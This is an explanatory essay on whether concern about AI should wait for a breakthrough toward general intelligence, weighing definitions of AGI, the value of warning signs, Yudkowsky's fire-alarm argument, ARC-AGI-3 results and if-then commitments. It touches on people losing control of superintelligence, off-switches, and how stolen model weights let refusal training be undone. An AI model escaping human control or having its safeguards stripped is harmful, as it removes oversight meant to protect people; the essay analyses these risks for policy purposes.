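# Which AI breakthrough would justify concern about general intelligence, and whether scaling would carry AI past human ability

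## The question, its terms and the case for waiting

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do most of the intellectual tasks people do, including unfamiliar ones, at about human level. Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds the best humans in nearly all intellectual work. Since the 1960s some researchers have argued that human-level AI could lead quickly to superintelligence, and that people might then lose control of it. Many who accept that possibility still think it is too early to worry. They think alarm would be justified only after a breakthrough towards general intelligence, and that until then people should focus on the harm AI already does.

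This is an argument about timing. Written out, it has four premises:

1. No system with general intelligence is near.
2. A recognisable sign will appear before a dangerous system does.
3. After the sign, abilities will grow slowly enough to leave time.
4. Institutions can act effectively in that time.

So concern can wait for the sign.

The computer scientist Oren Etzioni, who then ran the Allen Institute for AI, made a well-known version of the case for waiting in a 2020 MIT Technology Review article on how to know whether AI is about to destroy civilisation. He wrote that the field was "decades away from the versatile abilities of a five-year-old child". He argued that advances such as fully self-driving cars and AI doctors would be canaries in the coal mine. Once one of them appeared, there would be "ample time before the emergence of human-level AI" to design off-switches and decide which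 lines AI must not cross. He wrote that worrying without such signs distracts from AI's effect on jobs and from discrimination in sentencing and credit scoring.

Etzioni's window ends at human-level AI because, as he noted, many computer scientists expect superintelligence to follow quickly after that. His version of premise 3 therefore covers only the time between the sign and human-level AI. His version of premise 4 is mostly about engineering, since he assumed that researchers could design a robust off-switch given some years. The general argument also needs institutions, because an off-switch would help little if nobody had to install it.

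Noema's *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk* makes a similar case but puts the sign much later. It assumes, for the sake of argument, that a superintelligence emerges, and holds that "checkpoints" on any path to human extinction would still show when the risk should take priority. That makes premise 2 easier to believe, but the case then depends far more on premises 3 and 4, since people would be responding to a system that already outthinks them.

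Premise 1 cannot support the conclusion by itself. In an earlier article, Etzioni had cited a survey of AI researchers to argue against *Superintelligence*, the 2014 book by the philosopher Nick Bostrom. MIT Technology Review's *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence* replied that he had not addressed what made the book's argument strong. Bostrom's argument is about what a superintelligent system could do and why it would be hard to control, and it does not depend on such a system being near. If preparation takes thirty years, it would have to start within ten years even for a system forty years away.

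### How sure the premises must be

Suppose someone thinks each of the four premises has an 80% chance of being true. If the premises are independent, the chance that all four are true is 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 41%. A person who believes every premise should then still think that at least one is probably false.

The premises are independent if learning that one is true would not change anyone's confidence in the others. Independence is doubtful here, because slow growth after the sign (premise 3) makes an adequate response (premise 4) more likely. Without it, four premises at 80% each could have a joint probability anywhere from 20%, if no two ever fail together, to 80%, if they always fail together. Even in the best case, then, the argument has a one in five chance of failing. A cleaner method is to estimate the probability of each premise assuming the earlier ones hold. Multiplying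 these estimates gives the exact joint probability whether or not the premises are independent, and four estimates of 80% again give 41%.

Some premises matter more than others. If premise 1 is false but no sign has appeared yet, premises 2 to 4 can still support waiting, but no other premise can make up for the failure of premise 3 or 4. If premises 1 and 2 are certain and premises 3 and 4 are each 80% likely, there is still a 36% chance that the warning comes and the response is too late or too weak. If premises 3 and 4 are each 95% likely, that chance is about 10%.

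The 36% is not the probability of catastrophe, because a system might turn out harmless even if nobody prepared for it. If an unprepared world had a one-in-ten chance of disaster, the probability of catastrophe would be 3.6%. These numbers are illustrations; nobody has measured them. But people insure their houses against much smaller risks, and even a modest chance that premise 3 or 4 fails is enough to defeat the claim that all concern can wait.

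Etzioni anticipated this kind of reply and compared it to Pascal's wager, the argument that an infinite penalty for disbelief makes it prudent to believe in God, however unlikely it is that God exists. He pointed out that such reasoning can justify almost anything. His objection works against arguments that combine infinite stakes with minute probabilities, but not against a risk of a few per cent. To put the risk far below that, a defender of waiting would need to be nearly certain of premises 3 and 4.

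A better defence of waiting is that early preparation might be useless, because nobody can design safeguards for a machine without knowing how it works. The arithmetic does not refute this argument, because its strength depends on which preparations require knowledge of the final system and which, such as building expertise in government, do not. In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a study for the research organisation RAND, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) compare the problem with defence planning. Planners disagree about how likely a contingency is, but they prepare for the plausible and serious ones without waiting to agree.

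### How a current model is trained and run

Most of the systems in this debate are large language models. Such a model is a neural network, a long chain of arithmetic governed by billions of adjustable numbers called weights. In pre-training, the network predicts the next fragment of text across a vast collection of documents, and after each batch an algorithm adjusts the weights in the direction that would have improved the predictions. Developers then train the model further on examples of good answers, on human ratings and through reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts problems with checkable answers, such as mathematics and programming, and the algorithm strengthens whatever led to success. In R&D World's *OpenAI says 70% to AGI*, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman says that a model with better pre-training makes fewer mistakes when it tries out ideas, and so learns from them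 faster. To run the finished model, a computer feeds it the user's text, adds the next fragment it produces to that text and repeats. Many models write out long working before they answer, so extra computation at this stage can improve the answer. An agent is a model inside a loop of ordinary software, often called a harness, which carries out the commands the model writes and returns the results. The weights normally stay fixed during use, so a model loses what it learned in one session unless the software saves notes.

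### General intelligence, human level and superintelligence

Published definitions of AGI differ over what they measure and which humans they take as the standard. Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2023) introduced the "Levels of AGI" in *Position*, a Google DeepMind paper that rates systems by performance and generality. A "Competent AGI" must reach at least the 50th percentile of skilled adults on most non-physical tasks, and the range of tasks must include learning new skills. For English prose, the skilled adults are people who are literate and fluent in English. Higher levels require the 90th and 99th percentiles, and superintelligence must outperform every human across a wide range of tasks.

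*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) sets the standard at the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. It divides cognition into ten abilities, using a theory that psychologists built from a century of test results, and gives each ability ten points out of a hundred. OpenAI's GPT-4 (2023) scored 27, and its GPT-5 (2025) scored 57. The paper defines superintelligence as AI that *greatly* exceeds human performance in virtually all domains, so AI that only slightly outperformed the best humans would meet Morris and colleagues' definition but not this one.

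"Human level" can mean the level of the average practitioner of each skill or that of one adult who is good all round. Some forecasters define it as the level of the best professional in every field, which is far more demanding. Unless a source defines it differently, the term is used here in its plain sense, which is roughly what a competent adult who has learnt the task can do.

The differences show in a hard case, such as a hypothetical system that outdoes expert mathematicians but fails at ordinary office work. It loses track of last week's instructions and gets stuck in unfamiliar software.

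| Definition | Is it AGI? | Reason |
| --- | --- | --- |
| "Competent AGI", Morris and colleagues | Probably not | Superhuman mathematics is one skill, and the test is most tasks |
| Well-educated adult, Hendrycks and colleagues | No | Mathematics earns at most 10 points of 100, however brilliant |
| OpenAI's charter: outperforms humans at most economically valuable work | No | Much paid work is ordinary office work |
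| $100 billion in profit, a standard OpenAI and Microsoft reportedly considered | Possibly | The mathematics might earn that much |

The case is plausible because Hendrycks and colleagues gave GPT-5 full marks for mathematics but zero for storing long-term memories, a zero that fits the fixed weights described above. They warn that even a system with 90 points would be badly impaired if the missing ten were for memory.

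The answer in the first row is only "probably not" because Morris and colleagues do not specify the tasks or the share of them a system must pass. They expect that share to be very high but below 100%, so the imaginary mathematician would qualify if the office failures were rare enough. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026) builds on the levels with a taxonomy of human cognitive abilities, on the grounds that existing tests cover too little of cognition and compare systems poorly with people.

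Better tests may still not produce agreement. In *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, Aguilera Briones (2026) checked the claim that current systems are AGI because they beat a well-educated adult at many cognitive tasks against five families of definition. Only the family based on task performance supported the claim. Three others did not, and there was too little evidence to decide under the economic family. A single author chose and scored the definitions, and no independent rater has repeated the exercise, so it illustrates the problem more than it measures it. But the table above gives the same result on a smaller scale. Anyone who plans to start worrying "when AGI arrives" has to specify which definition they mean, or it may never be clear that AGI has arrived. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, acknowledged this problem in a 2024 interview quoted in Scientific American's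 *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where's the Finish Line?* He said he no longer thought of AGI as "a moment in time" and expected people to disagree even about the year.

### Three meanings of "breakthrough"

"Breakthrough" is no clearer than "AGI". It can mean a new method, a new ability or a new effect in the world, and these can be years apart.

A new method is an idea about how to build or train AI. The transformer, the network design behind today's language models, is the standard example. Google researchers published it in 2017 as an advance in machine translation, and few readers could have predicted what it would lead to. Waiting for a new method also assumes that AGI needs one. If known methods needed only more computing power and data to reach AGI, this kind of breakthrough might never come.

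A new ability is something that no earlier system could do. Etzioni's canary was a "fundamental new capability" in this sense. Sarma and colleagues point out that such an ability will probably exist first inside the company that developed it, and that the broad abilities of most concern may be hard to confirm with a laboratory test. For these reasons, the public could learn of a new ability late.

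A new effect is a change in output, employment, security or politics that people outside the field can measure. Sarma and colleagues distinguish this from the existence of an ability and from its deployment. The delays between these stages can be long. American factories, for example, saw the productivity gains from electricity two to four decades after they began to adopt it. Software can spread much faster (ChatGPT had 100 million users within two months), so AI may not have a similar delay. The distinction still explains some apparent disagreements, since a researcher who predicts AGI by 2030 and an economist who predicts no major effect on jobs before 2045 could both be right.

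The argument for waiting depends on what "breakthrough" means. A new method gives the most time but is the hardest to recognise, while an effect in the world is easy to recognise but comes when the system is already in use. Someone who picks an effect as the sign can therefore be surer of premise 2 but should be less sure of premise 3. It would be a mistake to be confident in both premises by using a different meaning of "breakthrough" for each.

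### Where AI stood in late 2026

In December 2025 METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, estimated that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 had a 50% chance of completing tasks that take a skilled person nearly five hours. In February 2026 OpenAI described GPT-5.3-Codex as its first model that was "instrumental in creating itself". The RAND study by Sarma and colleagues reports both. The study is also a small piece of evidence of what AI can do, since language models wrote most of its prose, though its human researchers had to correct invented citations and outdated facts.

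OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra followed in September 2026. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) reports that Astra scored 62.7% on ARC-AGI-3, a test in which a system must explore unfamiliar environments and infer the goal without instructions. That score used the standard harness, and Astra scored 99.9% with one that preserved its reasoning between requests. Jensen Huang, the head of the chip maker NVIDIA, said that "AGI has arrived", and Brockman said that he personally thought so too. Neither defined AGI. R&D World reports that Huang had made the same claim earlier in the year using a modest definition of AGI, as an agent that builds a briefly viral app worth a billion dollars. He had put the odds of 100,000 such agents building NVIDIA at zero.

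The most striking claims come from mathematics. In November VentureBeat's *AI is collapsing centuries of math and science research into days* (2026) reported that AI systems had helped to produce a machine-verified proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, which had been open for 167 years. This trade-press report deserves caution until mathematicians have examined the proof. It also notes that human researchers still set the agenda and supply the initial strategies. Even a sound proof would be another success on a hard problem, which is little evidence of ability at office work. *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, by Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus, argues more generally that success on particular tasks, including open mathematical problems, does not establish flexible competence in new situations. Astra's ARC-AGI-3 score is better evidence than most of how a system handles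 novelty, though the test environments are artificial.

Forecasts have also moved earlier. Sarma and colleagues report that the median forecast on Metaculus, a public forecasting site, went from about 2070 in 2020 to about 2033 in early 2026, using a less demanding definition of AGI than many. In a large 2023 survey, AI researchers gave even odds that machines would outperform humans at every task by 2047, thirteen years earlier than in a similar 2022 survey. Someone who still holds premise 1 can cite that 2047 median, which is two decades off. But the same researchers gave a 10% chance by 2027, so even their later median did not make "not near" a safe assumption. In late 2026, the case for waiting has to rest mainly on premises 2, 3 and 4.

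## What a warning sign must do, and how past ones fared

Premise 2 of the argument for waiting is that a recognisable sign will appear before a dangerous system does. A sign good enough to wait for has to meet four requirements:

1. It seldom appears when no dangerous system is near.
2. It seldom fails to appear when one is near.
3. It comes early enough for people to act on it.
4. People agree beforehand on what it means.

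A smoke detector that goes off whenever someone makes toast fails the first requirement, and one with a flat battery fails the second. Either requirement is easy to meet alone; for example, a detector that never sounds gives no false alarms.

### What a sign is worth, and what its absence is worth

Suppose someone thinks there is a 10% chance that a dangerous system will arrive within five years. Imagine 1,000 possible worlds that all fit what this person knows. The system arrives within five years in 100 of them and not in the other 900.

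Now take a sensitive sign, which has a 90% chance of appearing if danger is near and a 30% chance if it is not. It appears in 90 of the 100 dangerous worlds and in 270 of the 900 others. Danger is therefore near in 90 of the 360 worlds where the sign appears, or 25%. It is near in only 10 of the 640 worlds where the sign is absent, which is under 2%. Bayes' rule is the general form of this count:

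P(near, given the sign) = (0.9 × 0.1) / (0.9 × 0.1 + 0.3 × 0.9) = 0.25

If a strict sign has a 20% chance of appearing when danger is near and a 2% chance when it is not, it would appear in 20 of 100 dangerous worlds and 18 of 900 others.

| | Chance of appearing if danger is near | Chance if not | Probability of danger once it appears | Probability while it is absent |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
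| Sensitive sign | 90% | 30% | 25% | 1.6% |
| Strict sign | 20% | 2% | 53% | 8.3% |

The strict sign is closer to what most people mean by a breakthrough, and seeing it would justify real alarm. But someone who is waiting for a sign takes its absence as reassurance, and the absence of the strict sign only lowers the probability from 10% to about 8%. So a person who says "I'll worry when an AI does X", where X is extremely impressive, learns almost nothing from the fact that X hasn't happened.

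Oren Etzioni took this kind of reassurance from the absence of warning signs. In Stanford HAI's *Is GPT-3 Intelligent?* (2020), an interview by the philosopher John Etchemendy, he explained that he had proposed his "canaries" because he was tired of speculative debate about dates. Their collapse would mean that AI was closer than people thought, and until then the danger was still hypothetical and decades or even centuries off. The second inference holds only if the signs are sensitive, and Etzioni gave no reason to think that his were.

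A long list of strict signs would help. If ten of them were independent and all ten were absent, the probability would fall to about 1.4%, although there would be an 18% chance of at least one appearing when no danger was near. But the signs probably aren't independent. A company that kept its best system secret would hide all ten at once, and AGI might show none of them if it came by a route nobody had thought of when drawing up the list.

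Timing, the third requirement, also affects this calculation. Suppose the sensitive sign comes too late to use in half the cases where it precedes danger. The chance of seeing it in time is then 45%, and not seeing it today leaves an 8% probability of danger, which is hardly better than with the strict sign.

These percentages are illustrations. Nobody can measure the real ones, because that would take many histories in which AGI arrived and many in which it did not. We have only one, and people dispute how it will end. The fourth requirement matters because, without measurements, two people can watch the same event and disagree completely about how likely it would have been if there were no danger.

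### The fire-alarm argument

In his 2017 essay *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence*, Eliezer Yudkowsky argued that no sign will meet the fourth requirement until AGI is already running. Yudkowsky co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studies how to make advanced AI safe. His essay begins with an experiment involving smoke.

Latané and Darley (1968), in *Group Inhibition of Bystander Intervention in Emergencies*, asked students to complete a questionnaire in a room that soon began to fill with smoke. Of the students who sat alone, 75% reported it. When a student sat with two actors told to look unconcerned, only 10% did. In five of eight groups of three real participants, nobody reported the smoke, even when it was thick enough to make them cough. If each of three people had an independent 75% chance of reporting it, all three would stay silent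 less than 2% of the time.

The usual explanation is that people in an ambiguous situation try to look calm while they check how others are reacting, so everyone sees calm faces and concludes that nothing is wrong. Yudkowsky argues that a fire alarm solves this problem even though it isn't good evidence of fire. Most alarms are false, so smoke under a door is much stronger evidence, yet people who hesitate over smoke will walk out when the alarm rings. Everyone knows that everyone else has heard the alarm, and this common knowledge means nobody looks foolish for leaving.

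He expected plenty of smoke from AI but no alarm, for several reasons.

- People close to a discovery often fail to see it coming. Wilbur Wright told his brother in 1901 that powered flight was fifty years away, two years before they flew. In 1939 Enrico Fermi was 90% confident that a chain reaction in uranium was impossible, and three years later he oversaw the first one.
- A discovery happens when the best-informed people in the world are ready to make it. The average expert knows less than they do, so the average expert's sense that nobody knows how to do it is weak evidence.
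- Researchers judge distance by how hard their work feels. But work at the frontier always feels hard, because companies pay researchers to do what nobody can yet do easily. Yudkowsky guessed that one graduate student could do in a week whatever the whole field could do with neural networks five years earlier.
- The first impressive tasks that machines manage will tend to be the ones whose difficulty people had most overestimated. So every success is also evidence that the task was easy, and anyone who wants to dismiss it can say so.

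The last reason matters most for choosing signs because it applies to any test, however carefully chosen. It is a selection effect, like the one that makes the winner of an auction likely to have overpaid.

Yudkowsky also proposed a test of whether a person's hesitation is about the evidence. The person imagines that everyone on Earth thinks AGI has a 50% chance of arriving within some number of years and agrees on the right policy for that situation. If adopting the policy now feels very different from adopting it in that imagined world, the hesitation is about what other people will think.

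### How well the argument holds up

The bystander effect is fairly well established. Hodder Education's *Bystander intervention* reports that experimenters have replicated it in a variety of situations, though the early studies put nobody in real danger. Applying it to AI is harder to justify, because the students had minutes and said little to one another, whereas people have argued about AI in print for decades. The experiment makes it plausible that people hold back from acting on ambiguous evidence, but it doesn't show that all evidence about AI must be ambiguous.

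The historical cases are weaker evidence, because Yudkowsky picked them, and errors in the other direction are just as easy to pick. Etzioni told Stanford HAI that the Logic Theorist, a 1950s program that proved theorems in mathematical logic, convinced people that human-level intelligence was near. Yudkowsky accepted that people also said "fifty years" when the right answer was fifty years. He claimed only that the prediction sounds the same whether it is right or wrong. A few striking cases are enough to show that this can happen, but not how often it does.

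Yudkowsky also cited a survey of 352 AI experts. Their combined forecast gave a 50% chance that machines would beat humans at every *task* within 44 years, but when the question was about automating every *occupation*, the figure was 121 years. He took the gap as a sign that the experts had no real model behind their answers. A milder explanation is that those asked about occupations had first estimated dates for particular jobs and then felt bound to put "all jobs" later still. Even on that explanation, the earlier questions moved the forecast by 77 years, which makes it a poor basis for waiting.

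Experts did better on a concrete question. Yudkowsky asked a conference panel to name the least impressive thing they were sure AI would not do within two years. After a silence, one panellist said that no system would reach 80 or 90% on Winograd schemas, which test whether a reader can use common sense to work out what a pronoun refers to. The best scores were then 50 to 60%. The forecast seems to have been right. OpenAI's GPT-2, released in early 2019, scored 71%, against 92% for people, according to a comment under *Response to Oren Etzioni's "How to know if artificial intelligence is about to destroy civilization"*. But other language models passed 90% later that year, so the forecast would probably have failed if it had covered three years.

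Yudkowsky's predictions have a mixed record. He expected disagreement to last until the end, and it was still going on in September 2026. But he expected the heads of major AI groups to dismiss the idea that AGI was near, and some of them were saying that it had arrived. He also treated a machine that seems clever in conversation as roughly the same as AGI. Chatbots have seemed clever to many people since 2022, but most of those people did not conclude that AGI had arrived.

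The most useful objection is that people can be trained to respond to an alarm. They leave a building when a bell rings because schools made them practise. Governments and companies could likewise choose a somewhat arbitrary AI milestone, announce what they will do when a system reaches it, and rehearse. Yudkowsky replied in advance that nobody had made a convincing proposal of this kind, and that the next person to try would propose something different. That was a fair description of 2017, but it does not prove that people cannot agree, and AI companies have since set thresholds for particular dangerous abilities.

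His argument should therefore lower confidence that strong enough evidence will produce agreement by itself, though it leaves open whether people could create that agreement on purpose. It also gives a reason not to be reassured by an unchanging forecast. If someone rolls a twenty-sided die until it shows a 1, the expected number of remaining rolls is twenty before every roll, including the last. If AGI depends on insights that arrive unpredictably, the best forecasters may reason correctly each time and still say "probably not soon" until just before it arrives.

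### Choosing signs by method

Etzioni picked his signs by intuition. Cremer and Whittlestone, in *Canaries in Technology Mines* (2020), set out to replace intuition with a procedure. They start from an event that matters, such as human-level AI or the automation of half of all jobs, and then take three steps:

1. Ask experts which milestones lie on the way to it.
2. Draw a map with an arrow from each milestone to every other milestone it makes more likely.
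3. Pick out the milestones with the most outgoing arrows.

Those milestones are the canaries. The reasoning is that abilities build on one another, so progress on an ability that supports many others should come before a burst of progress elsewhere, even if the early progress is not impressive in itself.

For the first step, they recommend asking experts only about what they know. Few people have any expertise in "milestones towards human-level AI", but a machine-learning researcher knows where today's methods fail, and a psychologist knows which human abilities machines lack. For the second step, they recommend a workshop in which mixed groups of experts draw maps and then try to merge them.

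Their first application carried out only part of this plan. They interviewed 25 experts, 14 of them in machine learning or computer science and the rest in fields such as psychology, neuroscience and philosophy. Questions included what deep learning (the training of many-layered neural networks) would never be able to do. The answers gave 34 milestones, from grammar and common sense to causal reasoning and conscious perception. Cremer and Whittlestone then drew the map themselves. Two milestones had the most outgoing arrows:

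- **Symbol-like representations**, the ability to turn messy input into separate, abstract pieces that a system can recombine. They hypothesised that it underpins grammar, mathematical reasoning, concept formation and flexible memory.
- **Flexible memory**, the ability to store knowledge, recognise when it applies and update it. They hypothesised that it would unlock learning continuously, learning from changing data and acting in settings where rewards come long after the actions that earned them.

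They describe these results as preliminary, and an earlier survey had found that experts consider many different maps plausible. Later events give a rough test of this one. Language models now handle grammar, reading comprehension and much of mathematics, all of which were on the list of things deep learning had yet to do. If the map was right, models must have developed symbol-like representations, the first canary, some time ago. But nobody announced this as a milestone, and researchers still disagree about whether large models form such representations. Either the map's arrows were wrong or the change happened inside the models without anyone seeing it. If a warning sign is inside a neural network, researchers need a way to detect it there. Otherwise the public will learn of it only from the abilities it was supposed to predict.

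Flexible memory looks like the better choice. Hendrycks and colleagues gave GPT-5 a zero for long-term memory storage, which suggests that flexible memory is still a weak point of current systems. Memory is also fairly easy to test from outside.

*Artificial Canaries* (Cremer and Whittlestone, 2021), a longer version of the proposal, explains why governments need early signs. A technology's effects are hard to foresee before it is in use, and once it is in use it may be too late to change course. Cremer and Whittlestone want signs for applications that are near enough to influence but have not yet had their effects. They admit that this assumes a delay between the canary and what follows, and that progress after a canary could sometimes be very rapid. Their maps have arrows but no dates, so they bear on the first two requirements and leave the third open.

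A good map of what AI still needs is also a research plan, and Cremer and Whittlestone warn that publishing such a map could speed up the progress it was meant to monitor.

### The record

People have proposed many signs without any method, and enough time has passed to see what became of them.

| Sign | What people claimed for it | When AI met it | What followed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Beating the world chess champion | Some thought it would require progress towards general intelligence | 1997 (Deep Blue) | Better chess programs, and nothing close to general ability for two decades |
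| Beating a top Go champion | Some expected it to come shortly before AGI; others only said it was ten years off | 2016 (AlphaGo) | Related methods mastered other board games, and reinforcement learning later became part of language-model training |
| Turing test | Etzioni: it would show that human-level AI had already arrived | 2025 for a five-minute version; no agreed result for a long test run by experts | Little change in opinions about AGI |
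| Self-formulated learning problems | Etzioni: early warning | Partly, by 2026 | Too early to judge |
| Self-driving cars | Etzioni: early warning, once they drive at human level | Partly; driverless taxis have served the public in some areas since 2020 | Expansion from city to city |
| AI doctors | Etzioni: early warning | Partly, in simulated consultations | No system does a doctor's whole job |
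| Limited Turing tests | Etzioni: early warning | Winograd schemas in 2019; substantial conversation by about 2022 | Mass use of chatbots, then agents that write software |
| ARC-AGI-1 | A measure of how well a system learns a new rule from a few examples | December 2024, at great expense | Harder versions of the test |
| ARC-AGI-3 | A measure of how well a system explores unfamiliar environments | September 2026, on one of two official scores | Disputed claims that AGI had arrived |

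If nobody writes down a warning sign in advance, people can easily invent or deny it afterwards. For example, people often say that Go was once treated as one of the last things before AGI. When Yudkowsky repeated this, a reader asked who had said so and could recall only forecasts that Go would take another ten years.

AlphaGo is hard to score for another reason. In 2017 Yudkowsky asked whether it was a sign that AGI would arrive within ten years, and said that neither he nor anyone else knew. The ten years ended in March 2026. Six months later people were still arguing about whether AGI had arrived, so no one can say whether AlphaGo was a false alarm.

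Alan Turing proposed his test in 1950. A judge converses in writing with a person and a machine and tries to tell which is which. Etzioni did not count it as a warning, because he thought passing it would mean human-level AI already existed. But he also told Stanford HAI that the test as people usually run it measures human gullibility, and Etchemendy said the programs that did well had been built to mislead, for instance by changing the subject. In 2025, Jones and Bergen had judges talk for five minutes with a person and with OpenAI's GPT-4.5, which had been instructed to play a particular character. The judges picked the model as the human 73% of the time. The result changed few minds about AGI, and the doubts Etzioni and Etchemendy had raised five years earlier are a good reason why.

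Etzioni said he would begin a serious version with the SAT, the American college entrance exam, and then look methodically for weak spots. He suggested this in the same conversation in which he said his canaries had not fallen. OpenAI reported in 2023 that GPT-4 scored at around the 90th percentile on the SAT. No language model of 2020 could have done that, so the score reflected real progress.

His four published signs are the best-known attempt at a list. The first was a program that could decide what to learn, label its own data and define its own measure of success, all of which human engineers did at the time. OpenAI said in *Research acceleration* in September 2026 that its systems could carry out well-defined research tasks of a few days while people still set the priorities. That meets part of the condition. Waymo's self-driving taxis meet another part of the list, though they work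 only in areas the company has prepared for. They carry passengers with nobody at the wheel, and Waymo reports that they have fewer injury crashes than human drivers on comparable roads. For the sign about AI doctors, the best early result was probably a 2024 Google study in which specialists rated an experimental system above primary-care doctors on most measures, though the consultations took place by text and the patients were actors.

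The fourth sign has clearly appeared. Etzioni's example was Amazon's Alexa, which could not tell whether "it" meant a trophy or the suitcase the trophy would not fit into. He wrote that a substantial dialogue on a rich topic would count as a canary. Some research systems had already scored above 90% on Winograd schemas before his article appeared, and by 2023 anyone with a web browser could have such a dialogue with an AI.

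Etzioni said the "ample time" would start when any one canary collapsed, so it started no later than 2023. Anyone who adopted his list in 2020 and is still waiting for a warning in late 2026 has not followed it.

*Response to Oren Etzioni* objected in 2020 that his signs come too late to leave ample time. It argued that a machine that can interview patients, weigh complications and consult colleagues in unforeseen circumstances already has most of what general intelligence requires, so AGI would follow soon after. It compared his plan to funding disease control only after a local epidemic has started to spread. The objection is strong against the AI doctor but weaker against limited Turing tests, which machines passed at least three years before anyone could plausibly claim AGI. The signs did not arrive together or in the order of the list, and the first to arrive was the one that required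 the least contact with the physical world.

### Moved goalposts or poor tests

One common reading of this record is that people keep moving the goalposts, calling a task proof of intelligence until a machine does it and mere calculation afterwards. Another is that the tests never measured general intelligence, and that people were right to drop them when that became clear.

In terms of Bayes' rule, moving a goalpost means changing one number after the event. Suppose someone says beforehand that a sign, such as a machine passing a test, has a 90% chance of appearing if danger is near and a 30% chance if not. When the sign appears, their probability that danger is near should rise from 10% to 25%. If they then say the sign had an 80% chance of appearing even without danger near, their probability rises only to 11%. That revision is legitimate if they have learned something about *how* the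 machine passed, but if their only reason is that it passed, they are discarding the evidence.

The revision was legitimate for chess. Deep Blue only played chess, so its victory mainly showed that a machine can play superb chess without general methods. Etzioni said much the same of AlphaGo, calling its win a human victory because engineers had framed the problem and designed the solution. He was partly right, but AlphaGo relied on learning methods that worked on other games with little change, and Yudkowsky thought at the time that people could learn more from its win about the reach of general techniques than about Go.

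The excuse that a task was too narrow gets weaker with each later entry. A single language model can handle Winograd schemas, college entrance exams and open conversation without a separate design for each, so it is hard to argue that all of these tasks happened to have a narrow trick. Someone can still object, often correctly, that the model had seen similar material in training. That objection was part of the reason for the ARC-AGI series, which is meant to use problems that no system has seen before.

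François Chollet, then a researcher at Google, published the first version of the ARC test in 2019. Each puzzle shows a few coloured grids before and after some change, and the solver has to infer the rule and apply it to a new grid. The contest built around the test offered its main prize for a score of 85% by a system that stayed within a limit on computing cost. OpenAI's o3 scored 87.5% in December 2024, but its computing cost was far over the limit. In 2026 Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 98% at 52 cents a task. By then the ARC Prize Foundation, which now runs the tests, had released two harder versions.

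The stated aim of the ARC-AGI series is to find tasks that people do easily and AI does badly, so its tests have to change when AI catches up, even if replacing them can look like moving the goalposts. A reasonable compromise is to measure how long each version lasts. The first lasted about five years. When ARC-AGI-3 began in March 2026, the best system scored about half a per cent. Claude Opus 5 had reached 30% by 24 July, and GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on 3 September.

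That speed makes the test hard to use as a threshold. Under a plan to act when AI solves half the environments, there would have been no reason to act in July, and action would already have been overdue by early September. A lower threshold would give more time but cause more false alarms, as with the sensitive sign in the example above.

### Two scores on one day

In *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, the ARC Prize Foundation published two scores for Astra from the same day, 62.7% and 99.9%. The lower score came from the Standard harness, which treats every company's model alike. The higher score came from a harness that uses features OpenAI designed to manage what the model keeps in view as it works, including its earlier reasoning. People can solve every ARC-AGI-3 environment.

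Suppose a government had announced in the spring that it would act if any system scored 90% on ARC-AGI-3. On 3 September, one official score was well above that threshold and another was 27 points below it, so supporters and opponents of action could each have cited an official score.

One good reason to prefer the lower score is that it compares models fairly, and the Foundation treats it as the like-for-like figure. Another is that the company with the most to gain from a high score designed the features behind the higher one. If those features suit this test unusually well, the extra 37 points reflect something closer to the engineering that Etzioni saw in AlphaGo than to general ability.

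But the higher score seems more relevant for a warning sign. A sign should show what a system could do when people try to get the most out of it, and those people will not limit themselves to a neutral harness. Letting a system keep its earlier reasoning is also not obviously cheating, since a person who forgot all their working between moves would do badly in an unfamiliar environment too. The gap fits Cremer and Whittlestone's choice of flexible memory as a canary, because a crude substitute for memory, added in software, took a model from failing a third of the test to failing almost none of it. Keeping notes within one task is much less than they had in mind, but they did expect better memory to help in settings where rewards come long after the actions, among others.

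This makes it unusually easy to test whether someone is moving the goalposts. If OpenAI's features are a trick for ARC-AGI-3, they should add little when applied unchanged to other unfamiliar tasks. If they help there too, the higher score reflects something general, and anyone who insists on 62.7% is moving the goalposts. OpenAI described the test as saturated, while the Foundation said it was not claiming Astra was AGI. These statements are compatible, because a system can max out a test without having every ability the test was meant to represent.

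The gap also shows that a warning sign can appear without a new model. Both scores came from the same weights, so anyone who tested only the bare model, or tested only at launch, could miss a jump this large when somebody later improved the software around the model. A threshold based on such a test would have to specify that software and the computing budget as well as the score, and someone would have to repeat the test whenever better software came out.

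## Dangerous abilities and real incidents as thresholds

A system can be dangerous without being generally intelligent. A program that could break into most of the world's computers would be a serious threat even if it could do little else. If one such ability is enough to justify concern, general intelligence is the wrong threshold, and concern could be justified even if AGI is not near.

A test result showing that a model has a particular dangerous ability could replace AGI as the sign that concern is justified, and so could an incident in which AI does real harm. Both avoid most arguments about definitions, because experts can check whether a model broke into a well-protected browser far more easily than whether it is AGI. Both kinds of event happened in the summer of 2026, so we can look at what followed.

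### How an if-then commitment works

An if-then commitment is a promise by an AI developer, or a rule set by a regulator, to take a stated precaution if a model gains a stated ability. Holden Karnofsky, who helped to develop the idea in 2023 and later joined Anthropic, explains it in the Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024). It has three steps:

1. Name an ability, which Karnofsky calls a tripwire. His main example is the ability to advise a malicious person so well that they would have a substantial chance of making and releasing a weapon of mass destruction.
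2. Test models for it.
3. Fix the safeguard that must be in place before work continues. In the example, determined users must reliably fail to get the advice. Terrorists must also be very unlikely to obtain the weights, because anyone who has them could undo the model's training to refuse. A developer that cannot manage this should not release the model or even store it.

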